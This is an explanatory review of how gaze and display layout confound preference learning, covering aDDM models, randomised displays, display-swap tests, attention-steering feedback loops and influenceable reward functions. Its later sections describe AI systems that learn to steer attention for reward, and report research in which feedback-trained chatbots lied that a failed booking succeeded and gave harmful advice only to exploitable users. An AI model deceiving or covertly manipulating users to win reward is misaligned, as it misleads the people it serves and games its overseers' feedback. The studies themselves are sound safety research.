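Comparing only trials with equal dwell times, instead of using the aDDM, can also remove part of a preference. Suppose again that looking has no effect and the wearer likes the pretzels more by one point. Because they like the pretzels more, they look at them for an average of 0.2 seconds longer before deciding. After deciding, they look at the chosen snack for another 0.3 seconds. On average, the pretzels therefore get 0.5 seconds more gaze than the chocolate when the wearer takes the pretzels, while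 the chocolate gets only 0.1 seconds more when they take the chocolate.

Equal dwell times are closer to the average for chocolate choices than to the average for pretzel choices, so trials with equal dwell times will include too many in which the wearer took the chocolate. If the difference in dwell time varies around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, the wearer will take the pretzels in 63% of the trials with equal dwell times, compared with 73% of all trials. Their one-point preference will look like about half a point. A standard regression that controls for dwell time would give the same wrong answer.

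This error occurs only when value and the decision both affect dwell time. If the wearer divided their gaze evenly before deciding, the chosen snack would get 0.3 seconds more on average, whichever one it was, and the equal-looking trials would give the right answer. When both effects are present, randomizing positions or adding trials would not remove the error.

Controlling only for the earliest looks would leave out looks that follow the decision, but it could still hide differences between people. In the main experiment by Teoh and colleagues, people whose choices put more weight on the stranger's payoff looked less at their own payoff early on, especially under time pressure. If their generosity affects their choices partly by changing where they look, comparing them only with selfish people who looked at the same things would make the two groups seem more alike than they are.

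Dwell time can also miss an influence on choice. In the experiments by Le Pelley and Newell, the timing of the prompt shifted choices towards the target even though people had spent less time looking at it overall. A correction based on dwell time would raise the target's score to compensate for the shorter looking time, adding to the error.

### Is it enough to predict choices?

One response is to predict choices without trying to infer what people value. A shop deciding how many bags of pretzels to order, for example, only has to predict how many customers will take from its shelf. If the display leads customers to choose pretzels, the shop should include that effect in its prediction.

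This works as long as the display stays the same. Suppose the assistant learns from the original display, where the pretzels get 70% of the gaze, and the shop then rearranges the snacks. The table uses the averaged aDDM formula to calculate how often the wearer would actually take the pretzels.

| Gaze share of the pretzels | Actual, θ = 0.3 | Assistant's prediction, θ = 0.3 | Actual, θ = 0.9 | Assistant's prediction, θ = 0.9 |
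|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (original display) | 65% | 65% | 32% | 32% |
| 0.5 (equally prominent) | 34% | 65% | 28% | 32% |
| 0.3 (positions swapped) | 13% | 65% | 24% | 32% |

On the original display, the assistant's predictions are exactly right on average for either value of θ, so testing them on that display can't reveal the problem. After the swap, the prediction is off by 52 percentage points if θ is 0.3, but by only 8 if θ is 0.9.

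The same thing can happen in other kinds of machine learning. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin that is always on the right. An AI system trained on the game can learn to run right instead of looking for the coin, and nothing in its training would distinguish the two behaviors.

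Search engines have a similar problem with click models, which predict what users will click on. Deffayet, Renders and de Rijke (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Click Models to Policy Distributional Shift*, note that researchers usually test these models on results ranked the same way as the training data, so a model that has learned the biases of that ranking can score well. They compared six types of click model in simulations and found that doing well on the usual tests didn't guarantee good predictions once the ranking changed. In a related paper, *An Offline Metric for the Debiasedness of Click Models*, Deffayet, Hager and colleagues (2023) prove that a click model has to remove the bias from the old ranking for its predictions to remain valid when the ranking changes.

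An assistant will usually face such a change as soon as it acts on what it has learned. If it suggests pretzels aloud or orders them online, the wearer is no longer choosing from the shelf where the assistant collected its data.

The danger grows if the assistant searches for the action with the highest predicted score, because it will tend to find cases where its model is too optimistic. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes experiments where reward models predicted preferences in test data almost perfectly. AI systems trained to maximise the learned rewards then moved into situations unlike those in the training data. They got high scores from the reward model but did poorly by the true measure. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and missing information could make the problem worse.

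Recording gaze and estimating θ would help the assistant predict what happens when the display changes, but θ may change with it. Eum, Dolbier and Rangel (2023), in *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases*, found that the link between gaze and choice was about half as strong when people could see the other snack out of the corner of their eye as when they couldn't. An assistant that estimated θ at a shelf where both snacks are visible would probably underestimate the effect of gaze in a phone app that shows one snack at a time.

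## Separating preference from the effect of looking

An assistant that controls the display can ensure that how easily a person sees each option is unrelated to how much they want it. If it can only watch, it has to rely on assumptions about how people look and choose.

### Randomising the display

Suppose the assistant suggests snacks on a screen and tosses a coin each time to decide whether the pretzels or the chocolate gets the prominent spot. The wearer's tastes can't affect the coin, so over many tosses, any systematic difference in choices between the two layouts must come from the layout. The assistant can also use the coin as an instrument to estimate how much looking affects choice.

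An instrument is something that changes a suspected cause (here, gaze) and has no other connection with the outcome (here, the choice). The coin is an instrument if it is unrelated to what the wearer wants, changes where they look, and affects their choice only in that way.

For example, the wearer might give the pretzels 55% of their gaze and take them 52% of the time when they are in the prominent spot, compared with 45% and 48% in the other spot. Ten extra percentage points of gaze then produce four extra percentage points of choices. The ordinary correlation between gaze and choice would probably be stronger, since it includes looks that happened because the wearer liked the pretzels or had already decided to take them.

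Looks after the decision can distort even this estimate. When the prominent spot leads the wearer to take the pretzels more often, the wearer also spends more time looking at them after deciding. If only eight of the ten extra points of gaze came before the decision, those eight points produced the four-point rise in choices, so ten points would produce a rise of five.

Highlighting is often a bad instrument. If the app draws a bright border around the pretzels, the wearer may think it marks a bestseller and choose them for that reason, even if the border doesn't make the wearer look at them longer. Cheung and colleagues mention salient displays and recommendations together as things that draw attention, but a recommendation also gives people a reason to choose. Position can have the same problem. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*,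 note that a search result's rank can affect how relevant people think it is, which they call trust bias. The assistant could reduce this effect by telling the wearer that it places the snacks at random.

An instrument also fails if it barely changes where people look. *Individual and contextual effects of attention in risky choice* reports that factors such as the size and screen location of gains and losses explained little of the variation in attention. With 1,000 choices under each layout, the difference in choice rates has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points. If the layout shifts gaze by ten points, the estimated effect of a ten-point shift has the same margin. If the layout shifts gaze by only one point, the margin for that ten-point effect grows to about 44 points, which makes the estimate useless.

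### Fitting value and gaze together

An assistant built into glasses can record the wearer's gaze and fit a model that jointly estimates how much they value each item and how much looking affects their choice, even though it can't rearrange a shop's shelves. The model can in principle separate the two because the same snack appears in many choices, and the wearer looks at it for longer in some than in others.

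Teoh and colleagues used this approach to deal with the circularity they had identified in studies of generosity. In their main experiment, 60 people each made 160 decisions about whether to accept a split of money, with either 1.5 or 10 seconds to answer. The model adds up evidence for accepting:

evidence = w_self × own amount + w_other × stranger's amount + w_fairness × gap between the amounts + noise

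The weights describe how much the person cares about each thing. An amount has no effect on the choice until the person has looked at it, and it has less effect whenever they look away. This reduction is the gaze discount. The researchers gave the model each person's gaze, millisecond by millisecond, and estimated the weights and the gaze discount together from the choices and response times.

They then fitted the model to half of the trials and used it to predict the rest. The predicted and actual changes in generosity under time pressure correlated at 0.48, compared with 0.22 for a model without gaze.

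The comparison somewhat favours the gaze model, because that model also used the gaze recorded in the trials it was predicting. If some of that gaze came after the decision, it would have revealed the choice the model was meant to predict.

The same problem can distort the estimated preferences. The model allows only 0.08 seconds between the decision and the key press, and treats all gaze before those 0.08 seconds as a possible influence on the choice. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* suggests that people choosing snacks may spend several tenths of a second looking at the one they have already chosen. In an extreme case, the wearer always looks at each snack for 1.2 seconds, decides, and then looks at the chosen one for another 0.6 seconds. The chosen snack gets 60% of the gaze every time, although looking had no effect on the choice. A joint fit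 that ignored the gaze after the decision would estimate a strong effect of looking and attribute part of the wearer's real preference to it.

The altruism study is probably less vulnerable to this than a snack experiment, because people looked at two amounts of money but chose whether to accept or reject the split. Someone who has decided to accept has no obvious reason to keep looking at one amount more than the other. The researchers also ran an online experiment in which they controlled where people looked first, and they found an effect under time pressure without relying on the model.

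The same eye-tracking recordings can also give different estimates of preference, depending on how the model represents gaze. *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*, a review, describes models in which looking affects the choice directly, models in which it changes how much a product's features count, and models in which something else, such as a shelf layout, affects the choice by changing where people look.

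Hayes and Touchard (2026), in *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data*, compared eight models on data from 133 people who learned by trial and error how many points different symbols gave. An additive effect of gaze worked best in one experiment and a multiplicative effect in the other. The researchers set the payoffs and could use people's feedback to estimate what each symbol was worth to them, an advantage that an assistant usually lacks.

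The sets of symbols also appeared in random order, so that people couldn't choose a symbol before seeing the set. But people could still decide some time before they responded. Because the gaze measure ran until the response, it could include looks that followed the decision.

### Using early and late gaze differently

A simpler approach is to use early gaze as evidence of interest and late gaze only as a sign that a choice is near. This avoids estimating θ, but the assistant needs a cutoff between early and late gaze.

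People's eyes move towards whatever they are about to select, even if they want to discard it, as Kovach, Sutterer and colleagues also found in *Two systems drive attention to rewards* (2014). The assistant can therefore infer from a late look at the pretzels that the wearer is about to pick them up, but not whether the wearer wants to eat them or put them back. It could use the look as a cue to show the price, but leave the look out of its record of the wearer's preferences.

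Early gaze is harder to interpret. Teoh and colleagues defined it as gaze in the first 286 milliseconds of a trial, when time pressure most clearly led people to look at their own payoff. People answered within that period in only 15 of 9,120 trials. Under time pressure, they took 0.86 seconds on average to answer, so most early looks probably came before the decision.

Those looks could reflect what people cared about because each person's own payoff was always on the same side of the screen, so they knew where to look before they saw the numbers. In the original snack experiment, positions were random, and the first look mostly reflected a habit of starting on the left. So if the wearer looks straight at the chocolate on a familiar shelf, they may be interested in it, but the same look on a new shelf could just mean that the chocolate is easy to see. Even on a familiar shelf, the look could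 be a habit, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge for their own task.

The assistant could instead drop the last second before each choice. This would remove much of the gaze that follows the decision, but it could leave the bias that Mullett and Stewart found in their simulations, where even random looks favoured the option eventually chosen well before the end. Counting only looks within a fixed period after the options appear avoids this bias, but may leave little useful information. In the experiment with AI-generated images, the first look didn't predict the choice.

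### Weighting by the chance of being seen

Search engines have a related problem. People click on the top result partly because they are more likely to see it, so click counts at different positions can't be compared directly. A common correction divides each result's clicks by the chance that a user saw it.

For example, a shopping app might show the wearer a list of snacks and let them save any they like. Over 100 visits, they save the pretzels 40 times and the chocolate 15 times. They notice the pretzels near the top of the list on 80% of visits and the chocolate further down on 20%. Dividing each snack's saves by the share of visits on which they notice it gives 50 for the pretzels (40 / 0.8) and 75 for the chocolate (15 / 0.2). The wearer would apparently save the chocolate more often than the pretzels if they always noticed both.

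Joachims and colleagues used this method on a search engine for scientific articles. To estimate how likely users were to see each position, they swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21 for a week. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) explains that these swaps compare the same results in different positions, so a lower click rate in one position must mean that fewer people looked there.

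The lowest position had about 12% of the top position's chance of being seen, so one click there counted as much as about eight at the top. The researchers then applied these weights to ordinary click records, without further swaps. In a live comparison, the resulting ranking did better than the search engine's existing hand-tuned ranking.

The researchers also ran simulations to test the effect of wrong weights. Overestimating a small chance of being seen did little harm, but underestimating one could do a lot, because it gave a few clicks enormous weight. Large weights also amplify noise. With little data, the method did worse than ignoring position unless the researchers capped the weights. With more data, the corrected ranking kept improving, while the uncorrected one hardly changed.

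Even a small swap experiment shows some users worse results. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) describes how to avoid this by learning the appeal of results and the effect of position together from ordinary clicks. But according to Hager and colleagues' proof, clicks on a fixed layout may not be enough to separate the two.

The correction can also fail when applied to gaze because it assumes that, after accounting for what the assistant has recorded, the wearer's chance of noticing a snack doesn't depend on how much they like it. If the wearer loves chocolate and notices it on 50% of visits instead of the assumed 20%, the correct figure is 15 / 0.5 = 30, and the assistant's estimate of 75 ranks the snacks in the wrong order. An eye tracker could give a better estimate of what this wearer notices, but it would miss anything they recognised from the corner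 of their eye.

The weights also account only for whether the wearer has seen an item, not how long they looked at it. If the wearer has looked at the pretzels for 1.8 seconds and the chocolate for 1.2, both count as seen, so the correction doesn't adjust for the extra 0.6 seconds spent on the pretzels.

### Response times

The time a person takes to choose can show how strong their preference is, since the drift-diffusion model predicts faster choices between options that differ more in value. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models by treating faster answers as a sign of stronger preferences, though it also discusses complications.

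Strength of preference matters when people disagree. If seven people out of ten prefer chatbot answer A by one point and the other three prefer B by three points, the average preference favours B by 0.2 points. But under the usual formula, people will choose A about 53% of the time, so a reward model trained on their choices will put A ahead by 0.1, even if it is given more choices of the same kind.

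*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times can be used to recover a group's average preference, even if every person is anonymous and makes only one choice. The method counts each choice of A as positive and each choice of B as negative, and gives quick choices more weight because people with strong preferences tend to answer faster. With the right weights, the average converges on the true average preference.

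The proof assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing. The researchers can estimate this amount from the response times. In simulations and on real choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, the method did about as well with this estimate as with the correct amount. The method that used only choices had an error that more data didn't remove. Echenique and colleagues note that standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times, and argue that developers should start recording them.

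*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a model that infers a new person's preferences from a few examples in its prompt. It proves that the model can't adapt to everyone from choices alone, but can when response times are added. The proof assumes that several people share the same preferences and follow a drift-diffusion model.

A quick answer doesn't always mean a strong preference. Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, had 42 supervised students and 164 unsupervised online workers choose between pairs of films, musicians and other things. The online workers answered faster, in 2.1 seconds on average compared with 3.2 for the students, but their choices were closer to random, probably because they were paying less attention. Wang and Zaman's model therefore estimates how engaged each person is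 as well as what they like. An assistant that ignored engagement might infer a strong preference when a wearer grabs the nearest snack without thinking.

An assistant can't detect the effect of the display from response times either. In the earlier example with θ at 0.3, the display made a wearer who prefers the chocolate seem to prefer the pretzels by 0.61 points. In the averaged model, someone who really preferred the pretzels by that much, and whose looking had no effect, would make the same choices at the same speed. An assistant that used both choices and response times would therefore become more confident that the wearer prefers the pretzels.

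### Is looking time evidence or bias?

*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines people's choices with their response times and how long they looked at the information. Thirty students each made 30 choices between mobile phone contracts that differed in six features, such as the monthly fee and the amount of data. An eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each feature, but the model did not use the time they spent looking at each contract.

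The method starts with many sets of values that a student might have. It then gives more weight to the sets that make the student's choices, response times and looking times more probable. It treats looking time as evidence of preference, not as a bias to remove. Of the arrows in the causal diagram from the first section, the model includes those from value to looking and to the decision. It leaves out those from looking to the decision, from the decision to looking and from the display to looking.

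It also isn't clear what a long look means. Jiang and colleagues describe looking time as a sign of how important a feature is. The students looked longest at the monthly fee, for 4.4 seconds on average, and the researchers conclude that it mattered a lot to them. Yet the fitted model predicts longer looks at a feature when the two contracts differ less in value on it. A difference in fees should matter more to someone who cares a lot about the fee, so the model would predict that they look at it for less time.

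Jiang and colleagues suggest that people have firm expectations for the features they care about, so even a large difference can seem small if it falls within the expected range. That is possible, but the fee may instead have been harder to weigh up or easier to see.

The best version of the method correctly predicted about 82% of choices in data it hadn't been trained on, roughly 11 percentage points more than a version using only choices. Looking times therefore seem to contain useful information. But the test used the same kind of display as the training data, so it couldn't show whether some of that information came from the layout.

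The method also assumes that response times and looking times are independent once a person's values are known. They can't be, because someone who spends longer looking usually takes longer to respond. The model therefore counts some of the same seconds twice, which tends to make its estimates seem more certain than they should.

### Asking the wearer

The assistant could ask the wearer which snacks they considered, and ignore comparisons with the rest. *Seen but not considered?* compares such reports with eye tracking and finds large differences. People often looked more at the kinds of product they said they hadn't considered. The researchers suggest that these answers partly reflect what people like. Someone who looked at the rice cakes and disliked them might say they never considered them. If the assistant then ignored the rice cakes, it would discard evidence of that dislike.

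Asking people which snack they like less, as well as which they like more, may work better. If looking favours whatever a person is trying to select, as in the model by Sepulveda and colleagues, putting the pretzels in a prominent spot should make people more likely to pick them in answer to either question.

Suppose the wearer picks the prominent pretzels 55% of the time when the assistant asks which snack they want, and 52% of the time when it asks which they would put back. If the display had no effect, these figures should add up to 100%. They add up to 107%, so the display seems to add 3.5 points to each, and the wearer actually wants the pretzels about 51.5% of the time. This calculation assumes that the display affects both answers equally and that the wearer finds both questions equally easy. Mitsuda and Glaholt's students were slower to pick what they disliked, so the second assumption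 may be wrong.

### The display-swap test

Any method for inferring preferences should give roughly the same answer when the options stay the same and only the display changes. An assistant that controls a screen can test this directly:

1. Choose two snacks and two layouts that are mirror images, so that each snack gets the prominent spot in one of them.
2. Pick a layout at random on each occasion, and record the wearer's gaze and choice.
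3. Infer the wearer's preference separately from the data for each layout.
4. Measure how far the inferred preference moves between the two.

Picking the layout at random matters because people's tastes can change over time. If the assistant used one layout all morning and the other all afternoon, it might wrongly attribute a craving to the display.

The table shows the result for the wearer who values the pretzels at 4 and the chocolate at 5, when the prominent snack gets 70% of the gaze. The assistant uses the reward-model formula to infer the leads from choices alone.

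| | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretzels' lead when they are prominent | +0.61 | −0.77 |
| Pretzels' lead when the chocolate is prominent | −1.91 | −1.13 |
| Distance moved | 2.52 | 0.36 |
| Average of the two leads | −0.65 | −0.95 |

If θ is 0.3, swapping the display reverses the inferred preference, so the assistant shouldn't rely on either layout alone. If θ is 0.9, the swap changes only the size of the chocolate's lead.

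The average of the two leads is the lead the assistant would have inferred if the wearer had looked at both snacks equally, and calculating it doesn't require an estimate of θ. The average is exact only if the swap moves gaze by the same amount in each direction. If the assistant mixes the choices from both layouts before inferring a lead, as in the earlier example of random positions, the preference looks weaker than the average indicates.

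Small effects take a lot of data to detect. With 100 choices under each layout, the distance moved has a margin of error of 0.6 to 0.7 points, which is small enough to detect the first effect but not the second. Detecting the second would take at least 300 choices per layout. The second effect is probably closer to what most assistants would face, because the average effect of longer exposure in the meta-analysis corresponds to a move of about 0.33 points. One wearer may never make that many choices between the same two snacks, so a developer would have to combine data from many people. The combined result could hide a few wearers who are much more sensitive to the display.

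The assistant can also measure the effect in money by adapting the staircase procedure that Le Pelley and Newell used to find the point where students had no clear preference. For each layout, it could adjust the price of the chocolate until the wearer chose the two snacks about equally often. If the chocolate has to be 30 cents cheaper in one layout and 10 cents cheaper in the other, switching layouts is worth 20 cents. The assistant should mix in other pairs of snacks, because a wearer who remembers their last answer may repeat it and hide the effect.

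A mirror-image swap tests only for the effect of position. If the pretzels come in a brighter bag, the bag moves with them, so its effect on gaze will look like part of the preference. Testing for the bag's effect would require changing the pictures as well.

The developer should run the test on everything the assistant infers, including any gaze-based scores, which can change even when the wearer's choices don't. But the test can miss double counting, because the inferred preference may stay the same while the assistant's confidence in it remains far too high. The developer can check for this by testing whether the wearer takes the predicted snack nine times out of ten when the assistant gives that prediction a 90% probability.

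## Assistants that direct attention and learn from the result

The display-swap test requires an assistant to pick its layouts at random, but for most assistants there would be reasons not to do this. If an assistant predicts that the wearer wants chocolate, it will tend to put the chocolate where the wearer will see it, perhaps by outlining it brightly in the glasses or placing it at the top of an app. This is attention steering, which means changing a display or its timing so that a person looks at a particular option.

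An assistant that directs attention creates a feedback loop. It arranges the display, which moves the wearer's eyes, and where they look may affect what they choose. The assistant then stores the gaze and the choice as evidence of what the wearer likes, and uses that evidence to arrange the next display. A biased display produces a biased estimate of the wearer's preferences even when a shop arranges the shelf and the assistant only watches, but an assistant that arranges the display also carries that bias into the next one.

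### Three rewards for the same highlight

How much harm the loop does depends on what the developer rewards. Suppose again that the pretzels are worth 4 to the wearer and the chocolate 5, and that highlighting a snack raises its share of the wearer's gaze from 50% to 70% during a three-second decision. The developer could reward the assistant for the time the wearer spends looking at the highlighted snack, for predicting the choice correctly, or for the rating the wearer gives the snack after eating it. The table uses the averaged aDDM formula and assumes that the later rating equals the snack's value.

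| Highlighted snack | Dwell time on it | Correct predictions, θ = 0.3 | Average later rating, θ = 0.3 | Correct predictions, θ = 0.9 | Average later rating, θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.5 s on each | 66% | 4.66 | 72% | 4.72 |
| Pretzels | 2.1 s | 65% | 4.35 | 68% | 4.68 |
| Chocolate | 2.1 s | 87% | 4.87 | 76% | 4.76 |

Highlighting any snack raises dwell time by 0.6 seconds, and would do so even if looking had no effect on choice. An assistant rewarded for dwell time would learn to highlight something constantly, without needing to know anything about the wearer's tastes.

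Rewarding an assistant for correct predictions gives it a reason to highlight the option that is already ahead. On an even display, the assistant's best guess is chocolate, which is right 66% of the time. Highlighting the chocolate raises this to 87%. The highlight makes the wearer easier to predict without improving the assistant's understanding of the wearer. If the assistant then treats these choices as if they came from an even display, the reward-model formula puts the chocolate ahead by 1.91 instead of 0.65, so the preference looks about three times as strong as it is.

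When the assistant's reward is the later rating, it gains nothing by highlighting the worse snack. Highlighting the pretzels lowers the average rating from 4.66 to 4.35, while highlighting the chocolate raises it to 4.87. This reward is also flawed, because people come to like what they have chosen. If choosing adds the same amount to either snack's rating, highlighting the chocolate still earns the higher reward. But an assistant that also decides when to ask for the rating could raise its reward by waiting until the person is in a good mood.

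When θ is 0.9, highlighting the chocolate improves predictions by only four points and ratings by 0.04, and it makes the preference look about a fifth stronger than it is. The gain in dwell time stays the same.

### How a wrong guess confirms itself

Now suppose the assistant follows a simple rule that many people would call good service. It highlights whichever snack the wearer has taken more often so far, and neither if the counts are tied.

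With θ at 0.3, the wearer takes highlighted pretzels 65% of the time and highlighted chocolate 87% of the time. Whichever snack is ahead in the count therefore tends to extend its lead, though chocolate's lead grows faster. If the assistant starts with no data, there is about a 22% chance that pretzels will end up permanently ahead, even though the wearer prefers chocolate. If it starts with a bias toward pretzels equivalent to three earlier purchases, the chance is about 87%. When pretzels do stay ahead, the assistant's predictions are right about two-thirds of the time, so its accuracy gives little sign that it has the wearer's preference wrong.

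With θ at 0.9, the wearer takes highlighted pretzels only 32% of the time, so the same hunch disappears after about eight choices on average, and the assistant eventually settles on chocolate. For these two snacks, a wrong hunch can sustain itself only if θ is below about 0.57.

A weak gaze effect can still sustain a loop between options that are almost equally good. If both snacks are worth 4.5 and θ is 0.9, the wearer takes the highlighted one about 54% of the time, which matches the average effect of longer exposure in the meta-analysis. Eventually, one snack takes a permanent lead. The wearer loses little because they enjoy both equally, but the assistant has recorded a preference that doesn't exist. Which snack leads may also matter a great deal to the companies that make them.

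### Accident, learned policy or design

The loop can happen even if nobody optimises it. The counting rule does not reward moving anyone's eyes, and its errors are a side effect of putting the likely favourite in front.

A learned policy can also exploit the loop. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and repeats those that earn more reward. An assistant trained this way could learn to use highlights because they increase its reward, even if nobody told it that they attract the eyes. Someone could also deliberately build in the steering, for instance by selling the highlighted spot to a pretzel company.

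All of these could produce the same display, but they would respond differently if highlights stopped moving the wearer's eyes. The counting rule would continue unchanged, a policy that was still learning would drop the highlights once they stopped increasing its reward, and the paid highlight would stay until the pretzel company noticed. The remedies also differ. Better statistics would fix the counting rule, but a system rewarded for the error needs a different reward, and a developer who profits from it needs a reason to stop.

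### Reward functions that an AI system can influence

The wearer's values stay at 4 and 5 in all these examples. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the harder case where an AI system's actions change what a person wants.

Their starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for the policy with the highest total score over a certain number of steps, called the horizon. Carroll and colleagues add a set of "cognitive states", which include a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state c has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one to another. The total becomes:

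total reward = sum over all steps t of R_c(state at t, action at t, next state)

The formula doesn't specify which c should be used for scoring at each step. This matters only if different versions of the person disagree about the best policy. In that case, the mathematics can't determine which policy is best, and someone has to make a moral judgement.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates the next one at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that time, showing him two in a row totals 0 and showing him three totals +100. A system maximizing this total over three or more steps will therefore convert him, although he starts out strongly opposed to it.

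Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but if Bob began as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep pulling him back whenever he drifted away. This scoring can also push people away from their starting point. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that scored his life by that initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him miserable.

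The researchers compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each:

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system may change people to make them easier to please |
| The person at the start | Early preferences can become locked in |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help them improve on that |
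| The person at each moment, with a ban on influencing preferences | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| The person at the next step only | The system ignores later harm |
| One version of the person, selected as the right one | Someone has to select it |
| Every possible version, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Doing nothing is often the only option left |

A shorter planning horizon removes some kinds of influence but not others. For example, the wearer would come to like the seaweed crisps after a month of being offered them. Suppose the wearer loses one point a day for those 30 days and gains two points a day afterwards. An assistant that plans a week ahead won't offer the crisps, but one that plans more than 45 days ahead will. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple model with two cognitive states, where the change from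 one to the other can't be reversed. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to cause the change.

But clickbait brings an immediate reward and erodes the user's trust later, so a system with a short horizon will choose it and one with a longer horizon may not. Highlighting a snack to increase dwell time also brings a reward within the same three seconds, so a short horizon wouldn't prevent it.

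The researchers judge whether a system influenced someone by comparing how the person's preferences change with how they would have changed if the system had done nothing. This comparison is awkward for a snack display, which can't do nothing because one of the snacks has to go on the left. A developer could use a random layout as the baseline, but that means deciding what counts as neutral.

### When steering counts as manipulation

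An earlier paper, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* by Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), reviews definitions of manipulation and groups their requirements under four headings: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether any path runs from the system's actions through the person to the reward. If the system is rewarded for correct predictions, one such path runs from the highlight to the wearer's gaze, to the wearer's choice, to the reward. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about recommender systems, which may gain by making their users more predictable. A system with this incentive may still never learn to influence people.

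A system has intent, as they use the word, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't imply that the system has a mind, and the designers remain responsible for what it does. One sign of intent would be that the system changes its methods to keep its influence when circumstances change, for example if the assistant switched from bright outlines to vibrations after the wearer learned to ignore the outlines.

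Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The wearer can see a bright outline without knowing that the assistant put it there to hold their gaze. Researchers can ask people what they noticed, but people tend to agree with leading questions and may misunderstand how the system works.

One can judge harm by asking whether the person would have been better off if the system had not acted. A wearer who takes the pretzels because of the highlight loses one point of value. This influence can also do good. Many more people register as organ donors when the form makes donation the default, although one could object that the default works by bypassing their reasoning.

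The paper doesn't settle which of the four a definition should require. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbot conversations, defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in people's beliefs, desires or emotions. By that standard, an outline labelled "advertisement" would probably not be manipulative.

### Interfaces that move choices

Falandays and colleagues tested an influence that would be much harder to notice. Eighty students heard 72 questions, half of them moral, and answered by using a mouse to move a cursor from the bottom of the screen to a box in one of the top corners. The computer picked one answer at random as the target. Whenever a student moved the mouse sideways away from the target, the cursor covered only 45% of the usual distance.

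Students chose the target 51.4% of the time, and the effect didn't differ significantly between moral and other questions. Some noticed that the cursor was slow in general, but nobody reported that it was slower in one direction. The researchers' explanation is that people start moving before they have finished deciding, so a slower cursor toward one box gives them more time to change their minds on the way.

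This experiment avoids the missing-trials problem of gaze-contingent prompts because the cursor was biased on every trial. The result only just reached statistical significance, and because the bias acted on hand movements, it shows that an interface can shift choices but not that it can do so through the eyes. Falandays and colleagues say that such a small effect gives little support to the idea that an interface could control a particular person's decision. They are more concerned about the combined effect on many small decisions. If the effect held across a million choices like these, people would choose the target about 14,000 more times than expected by chance.

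Research on mixed reality, which places virtual objects in a person's view of the real world, has mostly looked at cruder methods. In *The Dark Side of Augmented Reality*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested several "dark patterns", interface tricks that lead people to do things they didn't intend. They used a virtual street to simulate augmented-reality glasses. Touch cues designed to grab people's attention could influence how they moved, and more participants agreed to share personal data when a menu was placed behind an object such as a street light.

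Meinhardt, Demharter and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios*, showed 74 people two-minute videos of a city walk as it might look through such glasses. Some videos added false urgency, hidden information, emotional pressure or demands to register. Compared with a version that had only ordinary features like directions and weather, all four made people less comfortable, less willing to use the glasses and more resistant. Participants made no purchases, so the study measured how they felt about the tricks, not whether the tricks work. This dislike might discourage companies from using obvious dark patterns, but it would do little against tricks nobody notices, like the biased cursor.

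### Models that learn to influence their users

The best evidence that a system can discover such influence by itself comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. The main model, Llama 3 8B, had already had safety training and initially behaved well in almost every setting.

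In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted the failure, and they couldn't see the tool's error message. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, so that the user would drop the request. The second tactic is close to attention steering, since the chatbot changed what the user chose to get a better score.

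The researchers also simulated a population in which only 2% of users would reward harmful advice, such as encouragement to use drugs. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them. An assistant with gaze data could do something similar by highlighting things only for wearers whose choices closely match where they look.

Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task it replaced the lies with more of the subtle discouragement. The trained models often scored about the same as before training on standard tests of flattery and toxicity.

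Williams and colleagues simulated all the users and designed them to give feedback that a model could exploit. The results show that models can learn to exploit such feedback through ordinary training, but not how often real users give it. The researchers cite a study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions.

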